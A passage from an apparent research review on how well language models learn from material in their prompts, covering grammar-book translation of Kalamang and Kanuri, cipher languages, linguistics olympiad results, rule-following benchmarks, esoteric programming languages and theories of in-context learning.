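| Examples with glosses, tidied up | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Five examples per word, chosen for each sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

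The examples helped much more than the explanations, although they make up less than a fifth of the book. Aycock and colleagues say that the explanations add only 0.7 points for translation into Kalamang, comparing the whole book (34.4) with the tidied examples with glosses (33.7). Compared with the examples as the book prints them, the gain is 3.6 points. They attribute this larger gain to extra vocabulary. The explanations mention many Kalamang words in passing, and across the prompts they tested, the score rose with the share of the test sentences' words that appeared in the prompt.

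However, a gloss is a short grammatical explanation. The label "fish + object" shows what the ending *-at* does. Glosses raised the score for translation into Kalamang from 26.6 to 33.7, but made no real difference to translation into English, where a translator doesn't have to produce the right endings. The experiment is therefore good evidence that long prose descriptions add little once a model has glossed examples. It doesn't show that grammatical information is useless, and a measure that gives 34.2 to a translation with dog and fish reversed could easily miss some of the benefit of that information.

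Two more tests support this reading. In one, Gemini had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a version with its words out of order, and in the other, write glosses. The explanations again added little or nothing to the examples. But when the researchers replaced the explanations with a standardised list of grammatical features, such as the usual word order, the model did slightly better than with the examples alone and clearly better than with the whole book. At about 68,000 tokens, the list was not much shorter than the explanations, so its advantage over them, which Visser wrote for linguists rather than learners, probably came from its form.

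Adding a grammar book to the prompt could even lower translation scores for languages the model already partly knew. Gemini scored 26.6 when translating into Guarani without any material and 22.2 with a whole Guarani grammar.

The last row of the Kalamang table makes the same point. For each word in a test sentence, software found the five most similar examples in the book, and this prompt of about 800 tokens did better into Kalamang than the whole book of nearly 100,000. This is ordinary retrieval, because the store of examples was complete before the test. It also makes the cost of supplying a language look much lower than the length of its grammar would suggest. (Other methods, including *Cartridges*, *SIEVE* (2026) and *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026), use training on the book or on material made from it instead of a long prompt.)

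### Enciphered French and Latin

Tests on Kalamang leave some doubt about what a model has learned from the explanations, because they overlap with the examples. A model might also recognise a loanword or a pattern from a related language. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, avoided this problem by creating new languages from French and Latin phrases, replacing each letter with another letter or a pair of letters. This keeps the grammar regular but makes the words unrecognisable. For example, if *s* becomes *ka*, every French plural that ends in *-s* ends in *-ka* in the new language. For some of the languages, they also reversed the order of the letters and rewrote the grammar to match.

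The researchers used a different cipher for each of 1,400 test phrases. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini always received dictionary entries for the words it needed. In some tests it also received a passage from a grammar, and in others only the translated examples from that passage. With few exceptions, only an exact match counted as correct. The table shows accuracy when the model reasoned before it answered.

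| Task | Dictionary | Dictionary and examples | Dictionary and grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns, into the new language | 0% | 15% | 66% |
| All 14 kinds of phrase, into the new language | 0% | 1.8% | 9.5% |
| All 14 kinds of phrase, into English | 2.4% | 22.8% | 32.4% |

The explanations clearly helped here, which seems to contradict the Kalamang result. I think most of the difference comes from how the two studies supplied vocabulary.

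For Kalamang, the examples were a major source of words. Marmonier and colleagues instead gave the model every word it needed and tested only whether it could find the right form. An exact match also requires correct grammar, while a high chrF++ score does not.

Accuracy fell quickly when a phrase required several rules at once. With the grammar, the model got 31% of phrases with a masculine adjective right but only 3% of those with a feminine one. French dictionaries list adjectives in the masculine singular, so the model had to form the feminine before it could form the plural. When a phrase also included a verb, accuracy was between 0% and 2%.

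The researchers then trained the model on worked solutions in thousands of other enciphered languages made from French. Its accuracy on French-based phrases, again with new ciphers, rose to between 76% and 98% depending on the kind of phrase, but it stayed at 3% or below on Latin-based ones. When the model translated from the Latin-based languages into English, its accuracy fell from about 10% to 1%. The training presumably taught it more about how French-like grammars work than about how to use any grammar it is given. These results all come from one small model from 2024, so they are better evidence of why models fail than of where the limit lies today.

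### When the rules are complete but numerous

Petty and colleagues tested a larger model, GPT-5, on invented languages with complete grammars. Each rule pairs a pattern in one language with the corresponding pattern in the other. In their English-Japanese example, one rule pairs a verb followed by its object in English with an object followed by its verb in Japanese. Other rules pair "the box" with *hako wo* and "open" with *akemasu*. Together, the rules turn "open the box" into *hako wo akemasu*. The grammars had between 25 and almost 10,000 rules, and in the larger grammars most of the rules were presumably vocabulary.

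GPT-5's translations were almost always exactly right when the grammars were small and the sentences short. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached the several thousand words that a human language needs, and fell more gradually as sentences grew longer. The prompt contained everything necessary for a perfect translation, so missing information can't explain these declines. When the models made mistakes, they tended to choose the wrong word from the new language, make up a word or leave one untranslated. These are mostly errors in looking things up, so a model that could search the grammar with a tool might avoid many of them, although Petty and colleagues did not test this.

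The weights also affected which rules the model could apply. GPT-5 had no particular trouble with unfamiliar word orders, including an object-first order that is normal in fewer than 1% of human languages. But it did worse when the new language used Cyrillic or Hebrew letters, and very badly with Hebrew vowel marks. The words were equally new in every script, so the difference must come from how well the model handles each script.

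Camlang is closer to a human language, and people were tested on it too. *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces this invented language with a grammar book and a dictionary, and translates commonsense questions into it. GPT-5 answered 98% of the questions correctly in English but only 47% in Camlang, while people who had learned from the same two resources scored 87%. The model had the common sense that the questions required, and the human score shows that the resources were good enough, so the model failed mainly at using them. The researchers found that most of its correct Camlang answers came from matching individual words, with only limited signs that it understood the grammar.

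That result is the clearest case of people getting far more than a model out of the same book. It covers only one way of presenting the material to one model from 2025, so it doesn't establish an absolute limit.

### Help from languages the model knows

A dictionary helps a model less with a new language if the model can already guess some of the words. An English speaker can guess a good deal of *Tote le esseres human nasce libere*, which is Interlingua, an invented language based on European ones, but not of a sentence in Kotava, whose inventor made up the vocabulary from nothing. Jeong and colleagues found that a dictionary improved translation into English more for languages with made-up vocabularies like Kotava's. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained 9.8 points on average for those languages and 5.1 for languages whose vocabulary came from natural ones.

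Such guesses can make models look better at learning from context than they are. In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this with 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives words or phrases in an unfamiliar language with translations, and the solver has to work out the rules. The researchers swapped letters to disguise the languages while keeping the problems solvable. In Turkish, for example, the ending for "without" is *-siz*, *-suz*, *-süz* or *-sız*, depending on the last vowel before it, so they swapped letters only in ways that preserved this relationship between the vowels.

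The best models scored about 0.59 out of 1 on the original problems and 0.48 on the disguised ones. Only part of that drop reflects lost knowledge of the languages. The disguise also lowered human performance by 5.7% in an experiment with 172 people on six of the easier problems, probably because the words looked so strange. The models kept most of their score when they could no longer recognise the language, so they must have worked out many of the answers from the problem itself.

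### The olympiad jury

The best recent evidence comes from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. *The IOL-AI Challenge*, by Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, reports a competition in which models attempted the olympiad's five individual problems before the students saw them. The problems were still secret, so they could not have been in any model's training data. Members of the official jury graded five systems by the marking rules they use for students, without knowing which system had produced which solution. They gave marks for explaining the rules of each language as well as for correct answers.

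| System or threshold | Jury score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.5 |
| Gold medal | 70 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60.5 |
| Silver medal | 58.4 |
| Honourable mention | 35.3 |
| Best answers of four mid-size models | below 35.3 |
| Two entries from the open competition | bottom 5% of contestants |

Claude Opus 4.8 would have come fourth among the 255 students. Earlier studies found that even the strongest models did poorly on such problems, so conclusions about what models can work out from a small amount of text need to account for this result.

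All the systems received the same problems, which contain everything a solver needs, so the differences in scores came from the models and how people ran them. How people ran a model mattered a good deal. Competition entries had 30 minutes on one modest graphics processor, with room for a model of at most about 14 billion weights. Within those limits, the organisers' best attempt scored 9.4 on the automatic scoring, while the winning team scored 19.8 with the same model. The winners replaced an answer only when several further attempts agreed on a different one, and they took more care to extract a clean answer from the model's output. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered scores in the competition because it used up the time, although reasoning helped the best models on the disguised UK problems.

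But a larger budget was not enough for the weaker models. The four mid-size models had 27 to 32 billion weights and none of the competition's limits. Even when the organisers counted only the best of the four models' answers to each question, which an ordinary user couldn't do, the combined result fell short of an honourable mention. In the earlier notation, S was the same and b was generous, so the weights must account for much of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8.

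General competence probably explains the gap between the stronger and weaker models better than knowledge of the languages does. Here, that competence is the ability to form a hypothesis about a rule, test it on the data and apply it consistently. Sánchez and colleagues found that the strongest models knew something about the languages, but not enough to explain their success. This is evidence that a model's weights limit what it can do with material in the prompt, but through missing ability rather than missing knowledge. It is unclear which part of the training produced the ability, because the developers of the two medal-level models don't publish enough about how they trained them.

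The jury also noticed that the models tended to treat each question separately and sometimes explained the same feature in contradictory ways, whereas a good student builds one compact analysis that covers the whole problem. The organisers had asked for an explanation after each question, which may have encouraged the models to work this way. Weaker models also invented words and sounds that were not in the data.

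### Training a model to use the book

If the ability to use supplied language material is separate from knowledge of any one language, training on some languages should help with others. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, using two models with 3 and 4 billion weights. They trained the models on 11 languages and left out Kalamang. The prompt for each sentence contained relevant dictionary entries, a few translated sentences and, where available, grammar passages.

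They compared supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce reference translations, with reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own translations and receives a reward equal to their chrF score. The table gives the 4-billion-weight model's chrF scores, multiplied by 100. The five new languages include Kalamang.

| Model | Kalamang, no material | Kalamang, with material | Five new languages, with material |
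|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.7 | 25.6 | 18 |
| Supervised training | 13.6 | 28.6 | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 16.9 | 34.6 | 27 |

Reinforcement learning raised the Kalamang score by nine points with the material in the prompt, but by only about two without it, so most of the gain must have come from better use of the prompt. Supervised training raised scores more than reinforcement learning did on the languages in the training data, but it halved the average score on new languages, apparently because the model learned to rely on stored vocabulary instead of using the material in the prompt. Training that has nothing to do with a language can therefore greatly increase or reduce how much a model gains from written material about it.

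One Kalamang test sentence means "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold." Without the material in its prompt, the model trained by reinforcement learning translated it as "Rustam sees and hears the sound." With the material, the model wrote "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold." The first translation is fluent English and has the right name, but the model guessed the rest.

Šnajdr and colleagues also trained and tested models with one kind of material missing. For translation into Kalamang, the score fell from 34.6 to 26.3 without the dictionary, to 27.3 without the translated sentences and to 33.2 without the grammar passages. The grammar passages thus added the least, even for a model trained to use them, which agrees well with Aycock and colleagues' finding about prose explanations. The score again depends more on words than on grammar.

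### From puzzles to fluent use

An olympiad problem has at most a few dozen words, and its author has made sure that a solver can find every rule. A real language has thousands of words, many exceptions and many conventions that no grammar records. A gold-medal score therefore shows that a model can infer rules from a little data, but not that it could hold a conversation in the language or even translate a newspaper article.

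Shaw and colleagues tested how well GPT-4.1 could translate Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers, mainly in Nigeria and neighbouring countries, but little text online. They digitised a 373-page grammar from 1981 and gave it to the model with a dictionary. The test sentences were longer and more natural than the Kalamang ones, and native speakers could judge the results. A linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri translated some of the same sentences using the same books.

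To measure fluency, native speakers chose between one of these translations and one by another native speaker, without knowing which was which. To measure accuracy, native speakers translated both versions back into English, and an English speaker chose the one closer to the original. A score of 100 means the judges chose the two versions equally often.

| Translator and material | chrF | Fluency | Accuracy |
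|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, whole grammar and dictionary | 17.7 | 8.7 | 21.2 |
| GPT-4.1, examples and dictionary | 19.2 | 15.4 | 28.9 |
| Linguist, whole grammar and dictionary | 19.3 | 11.5 | 26.9 |

The judges hardly ever preferred the model's Kanuri. In one case, translation into Kanuri and back turned advice to keep away from anyone shouting in a public place into advice about people who investigate where meetings take place.

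The linguist did no better than GPT-4.1 with the same materials and produced equally unnatural sentences, which suggests that the problem lay partly in the books and not only in the model's weights. This is dependence on supply, because a grammar and a dictionary don't contain enough of what a fluent speaker knows. The evidence is modest, since there was only one linguist, who translated 102 sentences, and most of the differences in the table are within the margin of error. More practice or a larger collection of sentences might have helped both the linguist and the model.

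Among other things, a model working from a grammar book lacks knowledge of which expressions people use. In Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect from Switzerland, the word for June, *zarcladur*, comes from the verb for weeding. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* describes a model that translated it as "weeder". That is a correct reading of the word's parts, and no grammar rule would have prevented the mistake. A dictionary entry would have, but speakers know a great many facts like this, and for a language like Kalamang, many of them have probably never been written down.

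The evidence on whole languages also comes from older or smaller models. The Kalamang scores for large models come from Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, while the 2026 work described above used the language to test small models and training methods. The olympiad result makes it likely that a model like Claude Opus 4.8 would do better with Visser's book than those two large models did. It is hard to predict how much better, because the olympiad tests the ability to find rules, while the Kanuri translations suffered at least as much from a shortage of ordinary sentences to learn from.

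## Applying unfamiliar rules and procedures given in the prompt

Translation is a complicated test of whether a model can follow rules, because a translator also needs thousands of words and a sense of what speakers would say. The complete rules of a board game, or a company's complete procedure for launching a drone, can fit in a few pages. If a model has those pages in its prompt and still makes mistakes, the cause may be an ability missing from its weights, but not a missing fact.

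### Having a rule and following it

In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), Lewis Carroll imagined a Tortoise who accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The Tortoise does not see why he should conclude that the two sides are equal. Achilles asks him to accept also that if the first two statements are true, the two sides are equal. The Tortoise accepts this but still draws no conclusion. Achilles then needs another statement to connect the longer list to the conclusion, and the same problem recurs with every statement he adds.

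The Tortoise has all the information he needs but can't draw a conclusion from it. No new entry in the notebook can give him that ability, because he would have to draw a conclusion from that entry too. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used this regress in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) to argue that knowing how to do something does not consist in knowing truths about it. In his version, a pupil can recite an argument's premises, its conclusion and the rule connecting them, but still can't follow the argument.

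Suppose a drone company's manual requires airspace clearance for every flight, and a model with the manual in its prompt writes a flight plan that omits the clearance. The user can add "Always follow the manual." Reminders like this often help, but the reminder is one more rule to apply, so it can't help a model that doesn't apply rules at all. Some ability to apply rules must therefore be in the weights, because without it no amount of supplied material would help.

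The argument doesn't show how much competence a model needs, or whether each subject needs its own. A small amount might be enough for many subjects, just as a computer's processor can run both a chess program and a tax program with the same small, fixed set of operations. If a model's ability to follow written rules were equally general, it could work in any subject whose rules somebody had written down. But the ability may be narrower, and a model might apply tax rules well because it has read many tax codes, yet do badly with a system unlike anything in its training data.

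### Invented laws and unfamiliar manuals

CL-bench covers many kinds of rules. Dou and colleagues had experts prepare 500 contexts, each with several tasks, and spend about 20 hours on each context. The contexts average about 10,400 tokens, roughly a tenth of the length of the Kalamang grammar. GPT-5.1 scores 23.7% with the contexts but solves almost none of the tasks without them, so its score comes almost entirely from the information they provide.

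| What the context contains | Example | Average of ten models | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a subject | The law of a fictional country | 17.9% | 25.3% |
| A system of rules | A new game or programming language | 17.3% | 23.7% |
| A procedure | A product manual | 18.5% | 23.8% |
| Data or a simulation | Measurements of an electron's path | 11.8% | 18.1% |

Scores varied much more within these groups than between the first three. For example, GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of the legal tasks that involved finding and applying a provision in something like a reference manual. Models did worse on legal tasks that involved advising on a complicated case, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 points lower on these. Most models also solved fewer than 15% of the tasks about invented mathematical systems. The kind of work seems to matter at least as much as the subject.

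Most models also solved fewer tasks as the context got longer, falling from 25–35% when it was under 4,000 tokens to 5–10% when it was over 32,000. GPT-5.1 still solved 16.2% of the tasks with contexts over 32,000 tokens. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased its overall score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

Strict marking makes these scores look worse than they are. Each task has an average of 16.6 rubrics, which are yes-or-no questions about the answer, and a model must pass all of them. In the CL-bench leaderboard scores that Epoch AI, a research organisation, republishes, an answer that misses one requirement gets the same score as a blank answer.

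In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and told the model to skip the safety checks by using a command that did not exist. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but its alternative plan left out the drone's number, its destination and the compulsory request for airspace clearance. The model passed two of the four rubrics and failed the task. In another case, GPT-5.2 correctly calculated the angle at which an electron entered a magnetic field, but failed because it did not justify an assumption about the field's direction or state the units of the position data.

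If a task counts as solved only when every requirement is met, and a model meets each requirement independently with probability p, it solves a task with 16.6 requirements with probability p^16.6. A model that meets 95% of the requirements would then solve only 43% of the tasks.

A good score is also hard to define, because Dou and colleagues did not test people. The experts who wrote a context already know the answers, while other people may lack the background to understand it. The ten models are all from 2025, so newer ones may do considerably better, although GPT-5.2 scored only 18.1%, lower than its predecessor.

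### What models miss when the information is present

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, investigated why models fail these tasks. They first tried twelve existing methods, including ones that search the context, reorganise it or make the model criticise its own draft. None scored more than one point higher than simply giving GPT-5.1 the whole context, so access to the right passage was evidently not the main problem.

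They then divided the requirements into two types. A *content* requirement concerns what the answer states, and a *specification* requirement concerns whether the answer follows a local rule about form or procedure. For example, a manual might require the log to contain the exact label "Sequence_Gap_Warning" when an event number is missing from a record. A model that reports the missing event in its own words meets the content requirement but not the specification requirement. About 55% of the requirements in CL-bench were specifications and 23% were content. The two classifiers disagreed about the rest.

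Nearly all the specifications (95.5%) could be traced to the context, but only 23.3% could be inferred from the user's request. A model that reads the context only to answer the request can therefore easily miss them. GPT-5.1 failed 281 tasks by a single requirement, and in 75.3% of them that requirement was a specification.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that specifications are a key bottleneck and that most failures are near-misses, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. GPT-5.1 met 76% of all requirements but solved only 22.6% of the tasks, missing about five requirements per failed task on average. Only about a fifth of the failed tasks were a single requirement short. Specifications were not unusually difficult either, and they cause most of the failures partly because there are so many of them. The pass rates reported for eight types of specification average about 77%, almost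 the same as the rate for all requirements.

Their next experiment is more informative, because it separates having a rule from following it. They asked the model to read the context and write a private list of specifications before it answered. It then drafted an answer, checked the draft against the list and repaired any violations. At no point did it see the rubrics for the task. The share of tasks solved rose for all three models:

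| Model | Whole context only | With its own list of specifications |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22.6% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14.1% | 19.4% |

The improvement came from the lists' content. The score fell below its starting point when the researchers swapped lists between tasks, and it did not improve when they used the same amount of computation for general criticism.

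The lists covered 94.4% of the specification requirements, so the model could find and state almost every local rule. But it failed 72% of the tasks even with the rules written out in its own words. Under strict marking, a few gaps in the lists matter. A task has about nine specification requirements, so if the lists missed 5.6% of them at random, only about 59% of tasks would have a complete list. Even so, in many failures the model must have listed every specification and then broken one or got the content wrong. In this it resembles Ryle's pupil, though it follows most of the rules, unlike the pupil, who follows none.

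Results on a related benchmark, *CL-bench Life* (2026), suggest that unfamiliar subject matter is not the main reason for these failures. Its 405 tasks use everyday material such as group chats, personal notes and exercise logs. In one, the model has to work out the final date, place and attendees of a book club's dinner from a long chat in which several people change their minds. The best of ten models, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of the tasks, and the average was 13.8%.

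Models know plenty about dinners and book clubs, and the chat contains all the details they lack about this particular dinner. They still often confused one participant with another. The two benchmarks differ in many ways, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But if models do this badly with familiar subjects, a low score on an invented legal system is weak evidence that missing legal knowledge in the weights is the problem.

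### Programming in awkward languages

Programming languages make a cleaner test, because software can run a program and check its output. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, used five *esoteric* languages, which their inventors designed as curiosities rather than for practical work. The best known, Brainfuck, has eight commands that move along a row of memory cells and change or print their contents. This program reads two characters, adds their numerical codes and prints the character with the resulting code:

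`,>,[<+>-]<.`

The part in square brackets is a loop that subtracts one from the second cell and adds one to the first until the second reaches zero. Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a grid, and Shakespeare programs look like plays. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The fifth language, Unlambda, builds everything out of functions applied to other functions.

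Each model received a programming language's documentation and 80 problems, ranging from adding two numbers to classical algorithms. To solve a problem, the model had to write a program that produced exactly the right output in all six tests. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any esoteric language. All the problems solved in esoteric languages were among the 20 easiest.

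Adding three solved examples to the prompt made almost no difference. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 points, but averaging the results in their table gives about a quarter of a point. Letting a model run its program and correct it up to five times did not help much either. The highest score was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 reached this way in Befunge-98.

The errors differed between languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the models usually wrote valid programs that did the wrong thing. In the other three languages, 70–100% of GPT-5.4's programs were invalid. Models told to write only spaces, tabs and line breaks for Whitespace still added visible characters, such as an introductory sentence in English, even though they had the information they needed to follow that instruction.

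Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores mainly to a shortage of training data. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, had 684,596 projects labelled as Python in May 2026, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare. But the scores may also be low because these languages are hard by design. An experienced Python programmer who had just read the Brainfuck documentation would also struggle to write a prime-counting program in it at the first attempt.

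In reply, Sharma and Chopra point to AI systems that have solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems and improved on long-standing algorithms, and to models' good performance in less common but practical programming languages such as Rust. These examples show that models can solve difficult problems in familiar notation, but not how much of their trouble with Brainfuck comes from its rarity and how much from its awkwardness. Sharma and Chopra accept that a causal test would need an invented language whose complexity stays constant while the amount of training on it varies.

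Pyth, one of the rare programming languages in a study by Wang and colleagues, is less strange because it is based on Python. Worked examples raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%, presumably because the model could use what it already knew about Python. Knowledge of a related language in the weights can therefore affect how much a model gains from the same kind of prompt.

### The same languages with room to work

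A follow-up experiment gave models much more freedom. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six coding agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them edit files and run programs. The experiment left out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly. An agent could look up the language's specification, run its code any number of times and keep useful files from one problem to the next. It had three chances to submit each program, and after each attempt it was told only how many of the six hidden tests the program had passed.

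GPT-5.4 took part in both experiments, at the same setting for reasoning effort. The table shows the share of problems it solved.

| Language | GitHub projects | Documentation only | Up to five corrections | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

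In the earlier notation, W was apparently the same and the documentation was similar, but b was far larger. GPT-5.4's failures in the first experiment therefore did not reflect an absolute ceiling, although failing after five rounds of corrections had suggested one. A budget that looks generous can still be too small to establish what a model can't do.

The results also suggest that a language's rarity is not the main reason for the remaining difficulty. Whitespace, in which every model had failed in the first experiment, was the easiest language for all six agents. Brainfuck, which has by far the most public code of the four, was the hardest or joint hardest for five of them. Difficulty seems to depend more on how long and fragile the programs are.

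The strongest agents often avoided writing Brainfuck directly. Instead, they wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck program, which is called *metaprogramming*. To add two whole numbers, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed. The solution is much longer than the one-line program above because it has to handle decimal digits and minus signs. In Python, the agent could name each memory cell and reuse tested arithmetic code instead of keeping track of thousands of symbols.

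Sharma and colleagues then made the two strongest agents write Brainfuck directly. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27 of the 80 problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Both still did much better than any model had in the first experiment, so the freedom to test and revise accounts for part of the improvement and metaprogramming for much of the rest. Python wasn't essential, since GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems when it used JavaScript to generate its programs and 79 when it used Rust.

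These agents had no ready-made translator from Python to Brainfuck, so they built what they needed. But they relied heavily on knowledge of a familiar programming language in their weights. The experiment therefore shows that a model can make up for little practice in one language with extensive knowledge of another, not that general competence alone would be enough. The model may also have known some Brainfuck already. A model trained only on text from before 1931 can write simple Python, which is closer to a test of programming without any such background.

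### Written advice and working code

Sharma and colleagues tested whether knowing that metaprogramming works was enough for weaker agents to use it. They gave three of these agents written advice, based on what the strongest agents had done, to write a generator, build reusable parts, test them locally, and regenerate faulty parts instead of patching them. In a separate condition, the agents also received a small library of working Python code with routines for managing memory cells, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers, but no solutions. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

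| Agent and language | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice stated the right strategy, but agents given it did hardly any better. With the library, though, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the unaided score of the stronger Opus 4.6 in Brainfuck and beat it in Befunge-98. Sonnet's low score in Brainfuck was therefore not an absolute limit either.

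There are two reasons to credit the agents with only part of the gain. First, the library's code performs part of the task when it runs, unlike a document that a model only reads. An agent that has a reliable routine for printing numbers doesn't have to be able to write one. Second, the researchers took the routines from successful runs on the same problems, so they had a good idea of which ones would be useful. A library written by someone who had never seen the problems might have helped less.

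Claude Haiku 4.5 couldn't make use of the library, even with more attempts. Sharma and colleagues varied the number of times an agent could run its code on each problem, from three to unlimited. Opus 4.6 improved with more runs, while Haiku stayed close to its original score. Opus didn't do better simply by using more tokens, since it solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many as Sonnet. Within the ranges tested, neither the documentation nor the number of runs is what limits an agent like Haiku. A simpler library or a step-by-step tutorial might still have worked, so the result is consistent with an absolute ceiling but doesn't establish one.

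It is less clear what the stronger agents have that Haiku lacks. All six scored between 73% and about 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real Python projects, but their averages on the esoteric languages ranged from 11% to nearly 100%. The agents rank in almost the same order on the esoteric languages as on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests longer tasks at a computer's command line. One would expect this if both tests depend on a general ability to plan work, check it and correct it, rather than a separate skill with unfamiliar languages, but six agents are too few to prove much.

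### Rules that the model has to discover

Many real situations come without written rules. The average score on CL-bench is about a third lower when models have to find a pattern in data or work with a simulation than when they apply what the context states. Dou and colleagues take this as evidence that discovering rules is harder than following them. That is probably true in general, but the contexts for the discovery tasks are also about 60% longer than average, which may explain part of the gap. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks with experimental data, which is better than its score on the whole benchmark. It did poorly on the tasks with observational data and simulations.

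ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives the model no instructions. The model enters an unfamiliar game-like environment and has to find out by acting what its moves do and what the goal is. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%. By September it was 62.7% on the Standard harness, the foundation's common software for comparing models.

New models made this gain, so the change was mainly in the weights. More stored facts probably don't explain it, because the environments are designed to make players work out the rules during play. The newer models were presumably better at exploring, remembering what had happened and revising wrong guesses. Developers may also have trained them on similar games, in which case part of the improvement could be specific to such games.

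Results from *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of scientific thinking, make a purely game-specific explanation less likely. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 21.7% of first attempts, while GPT-5.4 succeeded on 0.9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 26.4%, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.8%. The published success rates imply only about 22 problems, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences are large.

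In both cases, better general competence seems to have raised a limit that might have looked like the result of missing knowledge. But these scores don't show how the older models would have done if given the rules. GPT-5.4, which discovered little in *DiscoverPhysics*, solved nearly every problem in Brainfuck once it had the rules, a computer to test its programs on and enough attempts.

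## Many examples in the prompt compared with training on them

When nobody has written down the rules of a task, a user can still put solved examples in the prompt. These examples may teach the model something missing from its weights, or they may only show which task the user wants, out of those the model already knows. The argument that missing knowledge puts an absolute ceiling on what a model can do depends on examples never teaching anything new.

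### Examples as evidence about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned the view that examples indicate a known task into a mathematical theory. Documents tend to be coherent. A short biography, for example, usually moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading, and the theory calls this hidden kind a *concept*. If the prompt is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 considers "Polish" the most likely next word, because the examples point to text that gives people's nationalities. In general,

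P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt),

where the sum covers every concept from training. Bayes' rule gives the last factor. It starts from how common the concept was in training and multiplies this by how probable the examples would be under that concept.

Suppose a prompt pairs countries with cities, and the model knows two tasks that might fit. It gives "name the largest city" a starting probability of 80% and "name the capital" 20%. The example "France: Paris" fits both equally well, so it changes nothing. The next example is "Turkey: Ankara". Say that this pair has a probability of 0.9 if the task is capitals and, allowing for mistakes, 0.05 if it is largest cities. Then:

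- Capital: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
- Largest city: 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04

The probability that the user is asking for capitals rises to 0.18 / 0.22, or 82%, and another example, "Canada: Ottawa", raises it to 99%. If the user then asks about Australia, the model will probably answer "Canberra". The prompt never mentioned Canberra, so the model got that fact from its weights and used the examples only to work out what the user was asking.

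If a model gives a task a starting probability of zero, no number of examples will help, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's answers become as accurate as possible with enough examples, assuming that the task is among the training concepts and differs enough from the others. They also trained small models on artificial text built from five concepts. Accuracy rose as the prompt grew from no examples to 64, but in-context learning failed on prompts from five new concepts.

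Whether this implies a limit in practice depends on what counts as a concept. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some unseen concepts by combining familiar parts, if it has learned general operations such as copying and reordering. If "use the translations given in this prompt" counts as a concept, the theory rules out very little and allows even translation from Kalamang.

### How many tasks the training has to cover

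Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested whether a model can learn a task it was not trained on. They used linear regression, where each task is a hidden rule that multiplies eight input numbers by fixed numbers and sums the results. A little random noise is added to the output. The model sees up to 16 examples and predicts outputs.

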